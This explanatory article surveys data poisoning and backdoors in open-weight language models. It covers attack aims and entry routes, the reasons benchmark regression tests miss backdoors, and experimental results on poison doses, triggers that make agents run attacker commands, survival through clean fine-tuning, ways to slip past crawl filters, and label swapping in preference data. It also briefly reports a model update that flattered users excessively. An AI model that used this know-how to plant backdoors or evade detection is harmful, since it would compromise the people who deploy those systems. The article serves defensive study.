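# Data poisoning of open-weight language models and its detection by repeated benchmarking

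## How training data shapes a model, and where it can be corrupted

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning model does. The first known attack, in 2006, misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail padded with words common in legitimate email, which caused it to discard legitimate email. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes both cases.

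A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and writes by picking one token after another. Its weights, the billions of numbers used to calculate those probabilities, store what it has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain, usually without seeing the training data. Many people alter such models and publish the results, so a company that downloads one has to trust strangers. One easy precaution is to ask each new version the same questions and check whether its score falls. How useful this is depends mostly on what the poisoner wanted and what the tester can compare the score with.

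### From raw text to a published file

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the weights enter it as random numbers. The training program takes a passage of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and measures the error by the log probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. For a passage x the error, or loss, is

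ℓ(x; θ) = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together and the sum runs over the tokens. The program then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would reduce the loss, and moves all of them slightly in that direction:

new θ = θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ)

Here B is the number of passages in one step, η is a small step size, and ∇ℓ, the gradient, collects the directions for all the weights. Repeating this operation over an enormous amount of text gives the model its grammar, its facts and its ability to write code. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model of 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers scrape this text from the web, and there is too much of it for anyone to read.

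A newly pretrained model does little except continue text. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start with requests paired with good answers and train the model on them with much the same update rule as in pretraining. Many then collect preference data, in which people compare two answers to the same request. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the first is trained further to make answers that the second rates highly more probable. The developer can save the weights at any point to a file called a checkpoint. Publishing an open-weight model means making a checkpoint available for others to download. Some of the people who download it fine-tune it again and publish their own checkpoints.

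Training computes a gradient from each passage in the same way, whether the passage is true or false and regardless of who wrote it or why, and then updates the weights using the sum of these gradients. The effect of a group of examples therefore depends on how consistently they push the weights in one direction and how much other text pushes against them. One web page that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome competes with a great many that put it in Paris. A nonsense phrase that occurs nowhere else has no competing text, and 250 tampered documents can be enough to give it a meaning, according to *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026).

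### What the poisoner wants

The NIST taxonomy sorts poisoning by the attacker's aim, and the aim largely settles whether a test score will move.

A degradation attack makes a model worse across many ordinary inputs. Vassilev and colleagues use the older security term, availability poisoning, because the attack leaves users without a working system. For example, if someone shuffled the answer key of a large collection of school exercises, so that sums carried the answers to spelling questions, a model trained on it would do worse at sums, spelling and probably much else. According to Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, such attacks usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy. That judgement comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, but the reasoning also applies to language models, because damage too slight for any measure to detect would hardly serve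 the attacker's purpose. An attacker who only falsifies labels may need to corrupt a large share of the training data to degrade the whole model.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on one subject or task, and needs no special phrase in the input. For example, if someone fills a text collection with pages that misplace Australia's cities and name Sydney as the capital, a model trained on it may get Australian geography wrong for everyone who asks, but answer other questions as well as before. The effect on a benchmark score depends on how many of the questions concern Australia. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, including 20 about Australia, and the clean model answers 800 correctly, including 16 of those 20. If the poisoned model misses all 20, its total score falls from 80% to 78.4%, a drop that a reader could mistake for noise. Its score on the Australia slice, the subset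 of questions about Australia scored separately, falls from 80% to zero. If the benchmark had no questions about Australia, the score would probably not change.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a string or a circumstance. For example, a cookery assistant might answer normally until a request contains the words "purple teapot", and then reply in rhyme. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) define the attacker's goal as a model that follows a malicious policy when the trigger is present in what it reads, and the normal policy otherwise. They measure these two behaviours separately. The attack success rate is the share of tests in which the model does what the attacker intended, and an attack counts as stealthy when that rate is high and success on ordinary tasks stays high. The backdoored models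 in their experiments maintained their success on ordinary tasks.

A backdoor should leave the clean score, the score on inputs without a trigger, roughly unchanged. An attacker picks a trigger that is rare in normal use, because a common one would set off the behaviour by accident and expose the backdoor. Benchmark questions are very ordinary text, so they are unlikely to contain the trigger, and a tester who does not know it could find it only by chance. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a model that turns formal on reading "Dear Sir" has learned the same kind of association.

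These aims overlap more than their names suggest. NIST, for example, classifies as targeted poisoning a case in which a trigger word makes a model summarise badly. Triggers have also grown broader. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes triggers which now include long text templates, themes and the choice of language as well as single tokens. A backdoor triggered by any question about gardening is hard to distinguish from targeted poisoning of the model's answers about gardening. For a tester, the label matters less than whether an ordinary set of questions would happen to meet the trigger condition. If the set includes gardening, the planted behaviour may lower the model's score.

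Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning can make a model more or less willing to refuse harmful requests, or make it refuse harmless ones, without a trigger. In their experiments, entirely benign examples were enough to weaken the safety training of some models. A change in behaviour after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of an attacker.

### Four ways in

Pretraining text gives attackers the most opportunity to corrupt a model, because it comes from so many places that no single body controls it. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, with the content stored on other people's servers. When domains on a list expire, an attacker may be able to buy some of them and put new material at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the replacement. Vassilev and colleagues describe a basic check against this. The publisher computes a cryptographic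 hash of each item, a short string derived from its exact bytes that in practice changes if even one byte does. The downloader recomputes the hash and discards any item that doesn't match. This catches changes made between publication and download, but not poison that was already on a page when the publisher computed the hash. It also discards legitimate corrections along with malicious changes.

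Shared fine-tuning datasets are smaller than pretraining datasets, so people can inspect a larger share of them, but each example also has more influence. A hundred bad examples are a negligible share of trillions of tokens but a tenth of a set of a thousand examples. Datasets of instructions and preferences often draw on many contributors to increase variety. Boisvert and colleagues model the attacker in this setting as an ordinary data supplier whose contribution is mostly useful but contains some altered examples. The attacks that Li and colleagues survey also most commonly assume that the attacker controls part of the fine-tuning data and has no access to the weights.

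Models now generate much of the data used for fine-tuning. Developers record what a strong model, the teacher, does and train a cheaper model, the student, on the recordings. When the teacher works as an agent, browsing sites and using software tools, it reads text that outsiders control. Boisvert and colleagues show that an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a tool's output that make the teacher misbehave when it reads them. The student learns from the recordings to misbehave when it encounters whatever trigger was on the page, so the attacker can poison the dataset without editing it directly. Developers who would screen purchased data carefully may well trust these recordings because they produced them in-house.

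The fourth route is to publish a tampered model, without touching the victim's data. An attacker can take a well-known model, plant a behaviour by fine-tuning it privately or editing its weights, and republish the checkpoint under a familiar name with a small suffix, as makers of honest variants do. In the NIST taxonomy, this is model poisoning because the attacker controls the weights and not only the data, but the result is the same for the person who downloads the file. Li and colleagues describe the same attack using adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that users download and merge into a model they already have.

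Fine-tuning a downloaded model may not remove such behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and other work in which they survived additional safety training. They also report that an attacker can prepare a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation, a routine step that stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and cost. Someone who runs the quantised copy therefore learns little about it from a clean test of the original file.

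### What open release changes

Closed models share most of this exposure. Their developers scrape the same web, and some let customers fine-tune models through an interface, which Li and colleagues count as a separate entry point. Open release makes the chain longer and leaves no one in charge of it.

Few developers of large models publish key details of their data sources, so people who use a model derived from one of these usually cannot check the original training data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, and found many generations of derivatives. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models made by supervised fine-tuning of an earlier model accounted for 21% of downloads, models with continued pretraining for 16% and quantised copies for 4%. About 7% of downloads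 were of models that had been altered at least twice.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines such a family as a tree whose root is a pretrained model. Every other model has exactly one parent and results from fine-tuning that parent on one task. The definition assumes that no intermediate generation is missing. But some models on Hugging Face merge several parents, and an uploader with something to hide can leave a parent out. One person could have introduced a backdoor at any undocumented step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that complex supply chains make backdoors easier to insert and blame harder to assign.

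A developer cannot recall a flawed open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that the April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It would not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of the paper. A developer can stop distributing a model, but copies already on other people's machines keep working, as do models derived from them.

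Open weights also give defenders tools that customers of a closed service lack, such as hashing. A user who records a checkpoint's hash can confirm years later that the file has not changed, and two laboratories can compare hashes to make sure they are testing the same checkpoint. A matching hash does not show that the checkpoint is free of poisoning, because a file that was already poisoned when its hash was recorded will also match.

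Whoever holds the weights file can also repeat an old test with the same weights, software and settings, without asking a provider's permission. However, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that one model can give different responses depending on the hardware, the software framework and even the batch of requests processed together. This happens even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens. Because computers round the results of arithmetic, (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and tiny differences can accumulate until the model chooses a different token. To repeat a test exactly, a tester must therefore keep the hardware, framework and batches the same as well.

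Finally, anyone who holds the weights, including independent researchers, can study them directly, which closed services ordinarily don't permit. A programmer can find a flaw in open-source software by reading the code line by line, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that users may have no comparable way to audit the billions of numbers in a model's weights.

### What a repeated test compares

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In the simplest case, each answer scores 1 or 0, and the benchmark score is the share of ones. A regression test reruns the same benchmark on a changed system and compares the result with a stored earlier one, the baseline. "Regression" here means a step backwards, as it does in software testing, not the statistical method. The baseline should include every individual answer, because an unchanged total can hide changes in the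 answers. If a new version gets 30 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong, the score stays the same despite 60 flips, which are questions scored correct in one run and wrong in the other.

The comparison is meaningful only if the rest of the test setup stays the same. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends that testers keep the scoring criteria the same across versions and record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and all the settings, including the wording of the prompts. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

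A downloaded checkpoint does not learn from use, so its weights stay the same and there is no point in testing it every week for gradual poisoning. The best-known early poisonings affected services that kept learning from their users after release, where a sound model could become corrupt from one day to the next. If a downloaded model's score changes while the file's hash still matches, the cause lies outside the file. The causes NAAIMES lists are quantisation choices, bugs in the software that runs the model, errors in the template that formats a conversation, and changes on the provider's side. Weekly tests do make sense as a check on the service for people who use an open-weight model through an endpoint, an address at which a provider serves it for payment, because they cannot hash what the provider is running.

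Repeated benchmarking detects differences between one version of a model and the next, between a parent and its derivative, between a model fine-tuned with a new dataset and one fine-tuned without it, or between two ways of serving the same weights. The first test of a poisoned release has no clean baseline. If the model scores 71%, the tester cannot know that clean training would have produced 74%. NAAIMES recommends comparing results with the developer's published score to catch faulty serving. But if the training data was poisoned, the developer tested the poisoned model too, and agreement shows only that both parties tested the same model. Scores of rival models are a poor substitute for a clean baseline, since models differ for many reasons unrelated to poisoning.

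An earlier version of the model, where one exists, can serve as a baseline, though an imperfect one. If the legitimate part of an update adds three points to a benchmark score and a degradation attack removes one, the new version still scores two points higher than the old, and a regression test that checks only for drops will pass it. The baseline must also predate the poisoning. If the bad data entered during pretraining, the base model is affected and every model derived from it may inherit the effect, so comparing a derived model with its parent can show no change.

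## Experiments that poison pretraining text

Someone who downloads a poisoned model rarely has a clean copy to compare it with, but researchers can make one. They pretrain two models of the same design on the same text, add a known amount of poison to one copy of the text, and compare the results. Because pretraining is expensive, researchers in most earlier work on large models poisoned only the fine-tuning data. In each of three studies from 2024 to 2026, researchers pretrained models from scratch and planted backdoors by poisoning a tiny share of the text. The results differ on whether larger models are easier to poison and how much of the effect survives later training on clean data.

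### Four attacks at one dose

Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025; preprint 2024). They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from an open dataset. Poison was inserted at random positions in the corpus and made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then turned each model into a chat assistant using only clean data, training it first on good answers and then on preference data.

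The researchers tested four kinds of attack. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private instructions in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The fourth, targeted poisoning, was meant to make the model favour one product over a rival or assert a falsehood, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing assistants. The researchers left out the format they used later, since an outside attacker would not know it.

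Gibberish is easy to measure with perplexity, which turns the log probabilities of a text's tokens into a single number:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 100 equally likely ones. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to score each response and counted anything above 100 as gibberish. With the trigger in the prompt, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts, even after both stages of clean training. Without it, their responses had the same perplexity as those of the clean models.

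Two of the other attacks also persisted. At every size above 604M parameters, the trigger for repeating the prompt extracted more text from the poisoned model than a handwritten request did from a clean one. For the product and factual comparisons, the researchers used questions that were not in the poison and measured which of two opposite answers the model assigned a higher probability. The poisoned models assigned the higher probability to the attacker's choice more often than the clean ones did.

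The attack on refusals failed because the models never learned the behaviour, not because safety training removed it. Complying with a harmful request requires a coherent answer, and the triggered models often rambled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this behaviour needs more poison than the others, and that a more capable model might learn it.

Only the gibberish attack was tested at smaller doses. A dose of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%, which is one million tokens. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. The experiment could not show whether an attacker has to control the percentage or the number. The difference matters in practice because 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 million tokens.

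### Counting documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, separated the two quantities in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a computing budget. The 600M model was therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the 13B model on 260 billion. To vary the corpus without changing the model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every run with three random seeds (different random starting conditions), for a total of 72 models.

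The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 held-out texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They considered an attack successful if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

Models of every size acquired a reliable backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, with perplexity rising by more than 200 by the end of training, but none did from 100. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600M model's corpus and 0.00016% of the 13B model's. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens, the largest model would have needed more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

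The number of poisoned documents needed can fairly be called "near-constant" across model sizes, though results varied somewhat at the lower dose. Anthropic's own account of the study includes charts of the increase in perplexity during training. With 250 documents, the 600M model's perplexity rose latest and least, finishing about 240 points up, compared with 400 to 500 for the 7B and 13B models. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 points for all four sizes. The backdoor typically appeared after the 600M model had read 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and after the 7B and 13B models had read 100 to 125. The larger models needed slightly fewer poisoned documents, even though these were separated by much more clean text. The runs with 100 documents seem to have fallen only just short of success.

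Gibberish is unusually simple to learn, so the team repeated the test with a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an openly documented 6.9B model, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poison in the new data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. They also started from three checkpoints trained on very different amounts of clean text, and all three learned the behaviour after about four fully poisoned batches.

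Those four batches contained roughly 4,100 passages, many more than the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish. Part of the difference probably comes from packing the poison so densely. The model updates its weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates. They found that the number of poisoned documents required stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, but 250 may not be enough for every behaviour an attacker might want.

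### Why clean text does not dilute a trigger

Souly and colleagues offer one explanation for this result. Larger models read more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but they also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects roughly cancel. Another part of the explanation is that a trigger absent from the clean text has no competing text, and a short formula shows the effect. Let ε be the share of poison in the corpus, and let P and Q be the probabilities of a piece of text in the clean and the poisoned documents. A model that fits the mixture perfectly will continue a context x with the text y with probability

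[(1 − ε) P(x) P(y | x) + ε Q(x) Q(y | x)] / [(1 − ε) P(x) + ε Q(x)]

If x contains such a trigger, then P(x) is zero, ε cancels, and only Q(y | x) remains, however small the poison's share. In practice, the poison must include enough examples for the model to learn the association. Clean text can still weaken that association indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for clean and triggered text.

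Unlike a backdoor, a degradation attack affects contexts that are common in clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this damage by training pairs of models, one clean and one poisoned, and comparing their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed the power law Δ ≈ C · εᵃ, where ε is the share of poison in the training data. Under this law, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less harm as clean text is added, so an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to add poison in proportion to the size of the corpus. This is why Halder and colleagues needed larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies did.

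The exponent a was not a whole number, which is odd. At the end of ideal clean training, the model's error is at a smooth minimum. A little poison shifts the model by a distance proportional to ε, and because the error curve is flat at the minimum, the error rises only in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth account of training gives a = 2 in general. They also show that a simplified model can produce other exponents when rare examples carry much of the information in the data, but the connection to real language models is still a hypothesis. Both C and a also change with model size and training time, which is a more practical obstacle to predicting the damage.

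Data from a fourth group provide another check on the count. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in models of 65M to 1.3B weights. They set the dose as a percentage, which can be converted to a token count because they trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight. At a dose of 0.001%, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 3.0 percentage points in the 65M model and by 11.2 points in the 1.3B model. But similar numbers of poisoned tokens had similar effects in models of different sizes. About 260,000 poisoned tokens moved the 65M model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved the 709M model by 11.1. At ten times those amounts, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

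Other pairs match less closely. About 600,000 tokens moved the 150M model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3B model by only 11.2. These figures describe the models before fine-tuning, which changed the results considerably. Still, they extend the count rule to targeted poisoning, where some competing text must exist. Perhaps ordinary web pages seldom compare the two companies as directly as the poison did.

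### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which at most 0.1% was poison. The planted behaviour, more harmful than gibberish, was to issue a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing. The researchers then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The three stages were training on good answers, training on preference data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards correct solutions.

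The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. A rare-string trigger is a sequence of symbols that doesn't appear in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary-string trigger occurs naturally at the target. The researchers used any file path containing a certain company's name, which users of that company's machines might well type themselves.

With the ordinary trigger and a 0.1% dose, the finished 4B agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. The average success rate for a single try was 50.9%. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% for 32 tries and 1.8% for one. Hu and colleagues justify the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. For someone running a single test, the single-try rate is more relevant.

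Success also depended heavily on the request. If every try had an independent 1.8% chance of success, 32 tries would succeed at least once in about 44% of cases (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44). The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered in a small group of requests. Likewise, a uniform 50.9% chance would make 32 failures in a row almost impossible, yet about 7% of requests with the ordinary trigger never set off the command.

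Several controls suggest that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poison never produced the command, with or without a trigger. The poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on requests that contained no trigger. File paths that did not occur in the poison triggered the command as well as those that did, so the models had learned the general pattern.

The comparison between the triggers is less reliable because the requests also differed. Requests with a company path asked for help setting up machines, sometimes with a remote script, so the planted command was a plausible response. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. The reported controls do not include the same setup requests with the company's name removed. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests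 rather than the trigger.

The form of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. One version used sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, much like the poison that Zhang and colleagues used. The other used ordinary-looking documents that stated the association as a fact. The factual documents produced the 92.7% result, while sample conversations with the same number of tokens reached only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites a learned pattern of response more easily than a learned fact. If so, an attack's failure in one form is weak evidence that it would fail in another.

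### Doses in a common unit

The studies report the amount of poisoned text either as a percentage of the corpus or as a number of documents, but the corpora differ and the documents vary in length. Converting all the amounts to tokens removes some apparent contradictions between the studies.

| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1 million | 0.001% | Persists through clean fine-tuning |
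| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | about 170,000 (100 documents) | 0.00006% to 0.003% | Fails |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | about 420,000 (250 documents) | 0.00016% to 0.007% | Succeeds at every size, before fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, ordinary trigger | 100 million | 0.1% | 50.9% of single tries (4B) |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare string | 100 million | 0.1% | 1.8% of single tries (4B) |
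| Hu and colleagues | Command, rare string | about 500,000 (2,500 documents) | 0.0005% | 0.07% of single tries (4B) |
| Hu and colleagues | Command, ordinary trigger | about 50,000 (250 documents) | 0.00005% to 0.0003% | No successes |

The two studies of gibberish had similar results, which together put the necessary dose somewhere between a few hundred thousand and a million tokens. The 250 documents in the last row of the table had no effect, but this doesn't contradict those results, because the documents had only about 200 tokens each and their total was an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used.

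About half a million tokens of poison, the amount at which the two behaviours can be fairly compared, reliably produced gibberish in a 13B model but rarely produced the attacker's command in the 4B agent. The agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests (14 out of 1,000). The same requests without the trigger never produced it, so the effect is probably real, but it comes from a single training run. In another single run, twenty times as much poison (10 million tokens) gave a lower rate of 0.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to chance.

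The findings on model size disagree even when expressed in the common unit. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable only to the attack that repeats the prompt, and saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Souly and colleagues found almost no difference between model sizes. Hu and colleagues report a steep increase with the ordinary trigger, from 13.1% at 0.6B to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B, and conclude that frontier models may be at least as vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues note that studies that poison fine-tuning data also disagree.

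The steep trend is hard to extrapolate from because it rests on three model sizes, each averaged over three seeds, and individual runs varied widely. The 1.7B models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, though all three 4B models scored higher. For the rare string, the ranges for the three sizes overlap or nearly do. The additional runs at lower doses fit the trend poorly. With 50,000 documents containing the rare string and a corpus scaled to each model, success in 32 tries was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. That 1.7B result is also higher than any of the three runs in which models of that size were trained on ten times as much poison, so a single run can evidently be very misleading.

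Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend after fine-tuning. At a 0.1% dose, the planted preference was 7.4 points above the clean level in the 65M model but only 2.6 points above it in the 1.3B model. The larger model had read 20 times as many poisoned tokens, so a difference in dose cannot explain this. The reason may be the form of the poison, which consisted of chat-style questions and answers. That form also worked poorly in the agents.

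Results from the largest models with a known backdoor from pretraining suggest that vulnerability increases slightly with size. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French-English models with 1.5B, 8B and 24B weights, whose developers planted harmless triggers that switch the output language so that others could study them. The models were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, far more than in any of the experiments above, and at most 0.005% of those tokens were trigger text. The French trigger worked in 91.2% of tests on the smallest model and 99.3% on the largest. These results give no evidence that size or a long training run protects a model, at least against a simple backdoor behaviour.

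### What later clean training removes

A backdoor that disappears during fine-tuning would do little harm to users of the finished assistant. Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune their 72 models, but they tested persistence on the Pythia models with the language-switching backdoor. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run, the freshly poisoned model sometimes also reacted to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training soon made these reactions rare, while much of the backdoor remained. A tester guessing at triggers would then have been less likely to set off the backdoor with a string that was only close to the right one.

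Fine-tuning had a much stronger effect. As a stand-in for safety training, the team trained the poisoned models on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. However, these examples taught the model to do the opposite of the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training does the same for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it includes many refusals. It is less clear that it would remove a backdoor that produces a strange command on a particular company's machines, because no developer would think to include examples that counter it.

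In the agent experiment, the backdoor survived clean training. With the ordinary trigger, the 4B model's success rate in 32 tries was 92.0% after training on good answers, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Straight after pretraining, the rate averaged only 30.2% across three models, apparently because a model that has not yet learned the chat format cannot respond to a request properly. One of the three stood at 1.3%, so a test of that checkpoint would have found almost nothing, even with the right trigger. The first stage of clean training raised the rate above 83% in all three.

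The results do not support a general rule that pretraining poison survives later training or that it fades. Gibberish and repeated prompts survived in the models of Zhang and colleagues, as did a preference for one company. That preference faded in the larger models of Graf and colleagues, who used examples from the same set of company comparisons but a different fine-tuning dataset. The content of the later training data seems to matter at least as much as the amount.

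### Getting past the filter

In all three main experiments, the researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves. A real attacker has to publish it and hope that a developer's crawler (a program that copies web pages) finds it and that the filters keep it. Anthropic considers getting poison into the training data the attacker's main constraint, more than the number of examples needed. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

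Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of poisoning a pretraining corpus through comments on other people's web pages. They simulated the attack on stored copies of pages, without posting anything on live sites. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When the researchers replaced existing comments with their own text, 71.9% of it survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters of a current open dataset. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of targeted pages would carry the attacker's text into the corpus. An attacker would therefore have to target roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus, which is feasible with automated posting. At the same odds, getting in the roughly half a million documents behind the 92.7% result would require targeting nearly 400 million pages.

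Editing Wikipedia may be a more efficient route. Zhang and colleagues defend their 0.1% dose by citing an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text just before its regular public copies appear. That would amount to about 0.27% of all tokens in the dataset they used. But Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in the newer dataset that Graf and colleagues examined, so the same attack would probably reach a much smaller share of it.

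Filtering also affects some kinds of poison more than others. Developers increasingly have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, it removed the gibberish attack, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived with their meaning intact. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence for working at a small, constant dose, is therefore one of the easiest to remove. Nobody has yet tested whether declarative poison like Hu and colleagues' survives a full commercial filtering process, or measured its effect in a model as large as those leading developers now train.

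## Experiments that poison fine-tuning and preference data

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times, and experiments at this stage cover many more models, behaviours and amounts of poisoned data than the pretraining studies do. Their results consistently show that a small number of poisoned examples can change a model, but conflict on whether larger models are easier to poison. The most recent experiment also casts doubt on the common remedy of adding more clean data.

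### Why a few examples are enough

In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) changed how models write poems by adding ten poisoned examples, roughly 3,000 tokens in total, to a fine-tuning dataset. Souly and colleagues needed about 420,000 tokens to plant a gibberish backdoor in their pretraining experiments. The planted behaviours differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large and has several likely causes.

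Fine-tuning datasets are small, so a few poisoned examples can make up a large share of the data. The ten examples made up 1.8% of Sun and colleagues' training tokens, whereas 420,000 poisoned tokens made up 0.00016% of Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. Fine-tuning also usually repeats the data, and Sun and colleagues' models were trained on each poisoned example six times. Finally, a pretrained model can already write about years, animals and countries, so it only has to learn when to mention one.

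In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples in batches of four. If 2% of the examples are poisoned, about one batch in 13 contains at least one poisoned example (1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.08), so at least a quarter of the examples used for that batch's update are poisoned.

An attacker at this stage therefore needs fewer examples than in pretraining, but they must make up a larger share of the data. Someone who publishes a fine-tuning dataset can easily supply 1% of what a small developer trains on, though few attackers could supply 1% of the web.

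### Poison in preference pairs

In preference data, each request x comes with two answers, y⁺ marked better and y⁻ marked worse. A popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without a reward model, the second model that learns to predict such judgements. It trains the assistant on the pairs themselves by minimising

loss = − log σ( β · [ log (p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

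Here p is the model in training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, β is a constant that sets how strongly the pairs count, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. If an attacker swaps the two labels, the expression in square brackets changes sign, and the same pair pushes the model in the opposite direction. An attacker can also leave the labels alone and add something to the better answer, such as a brand name.

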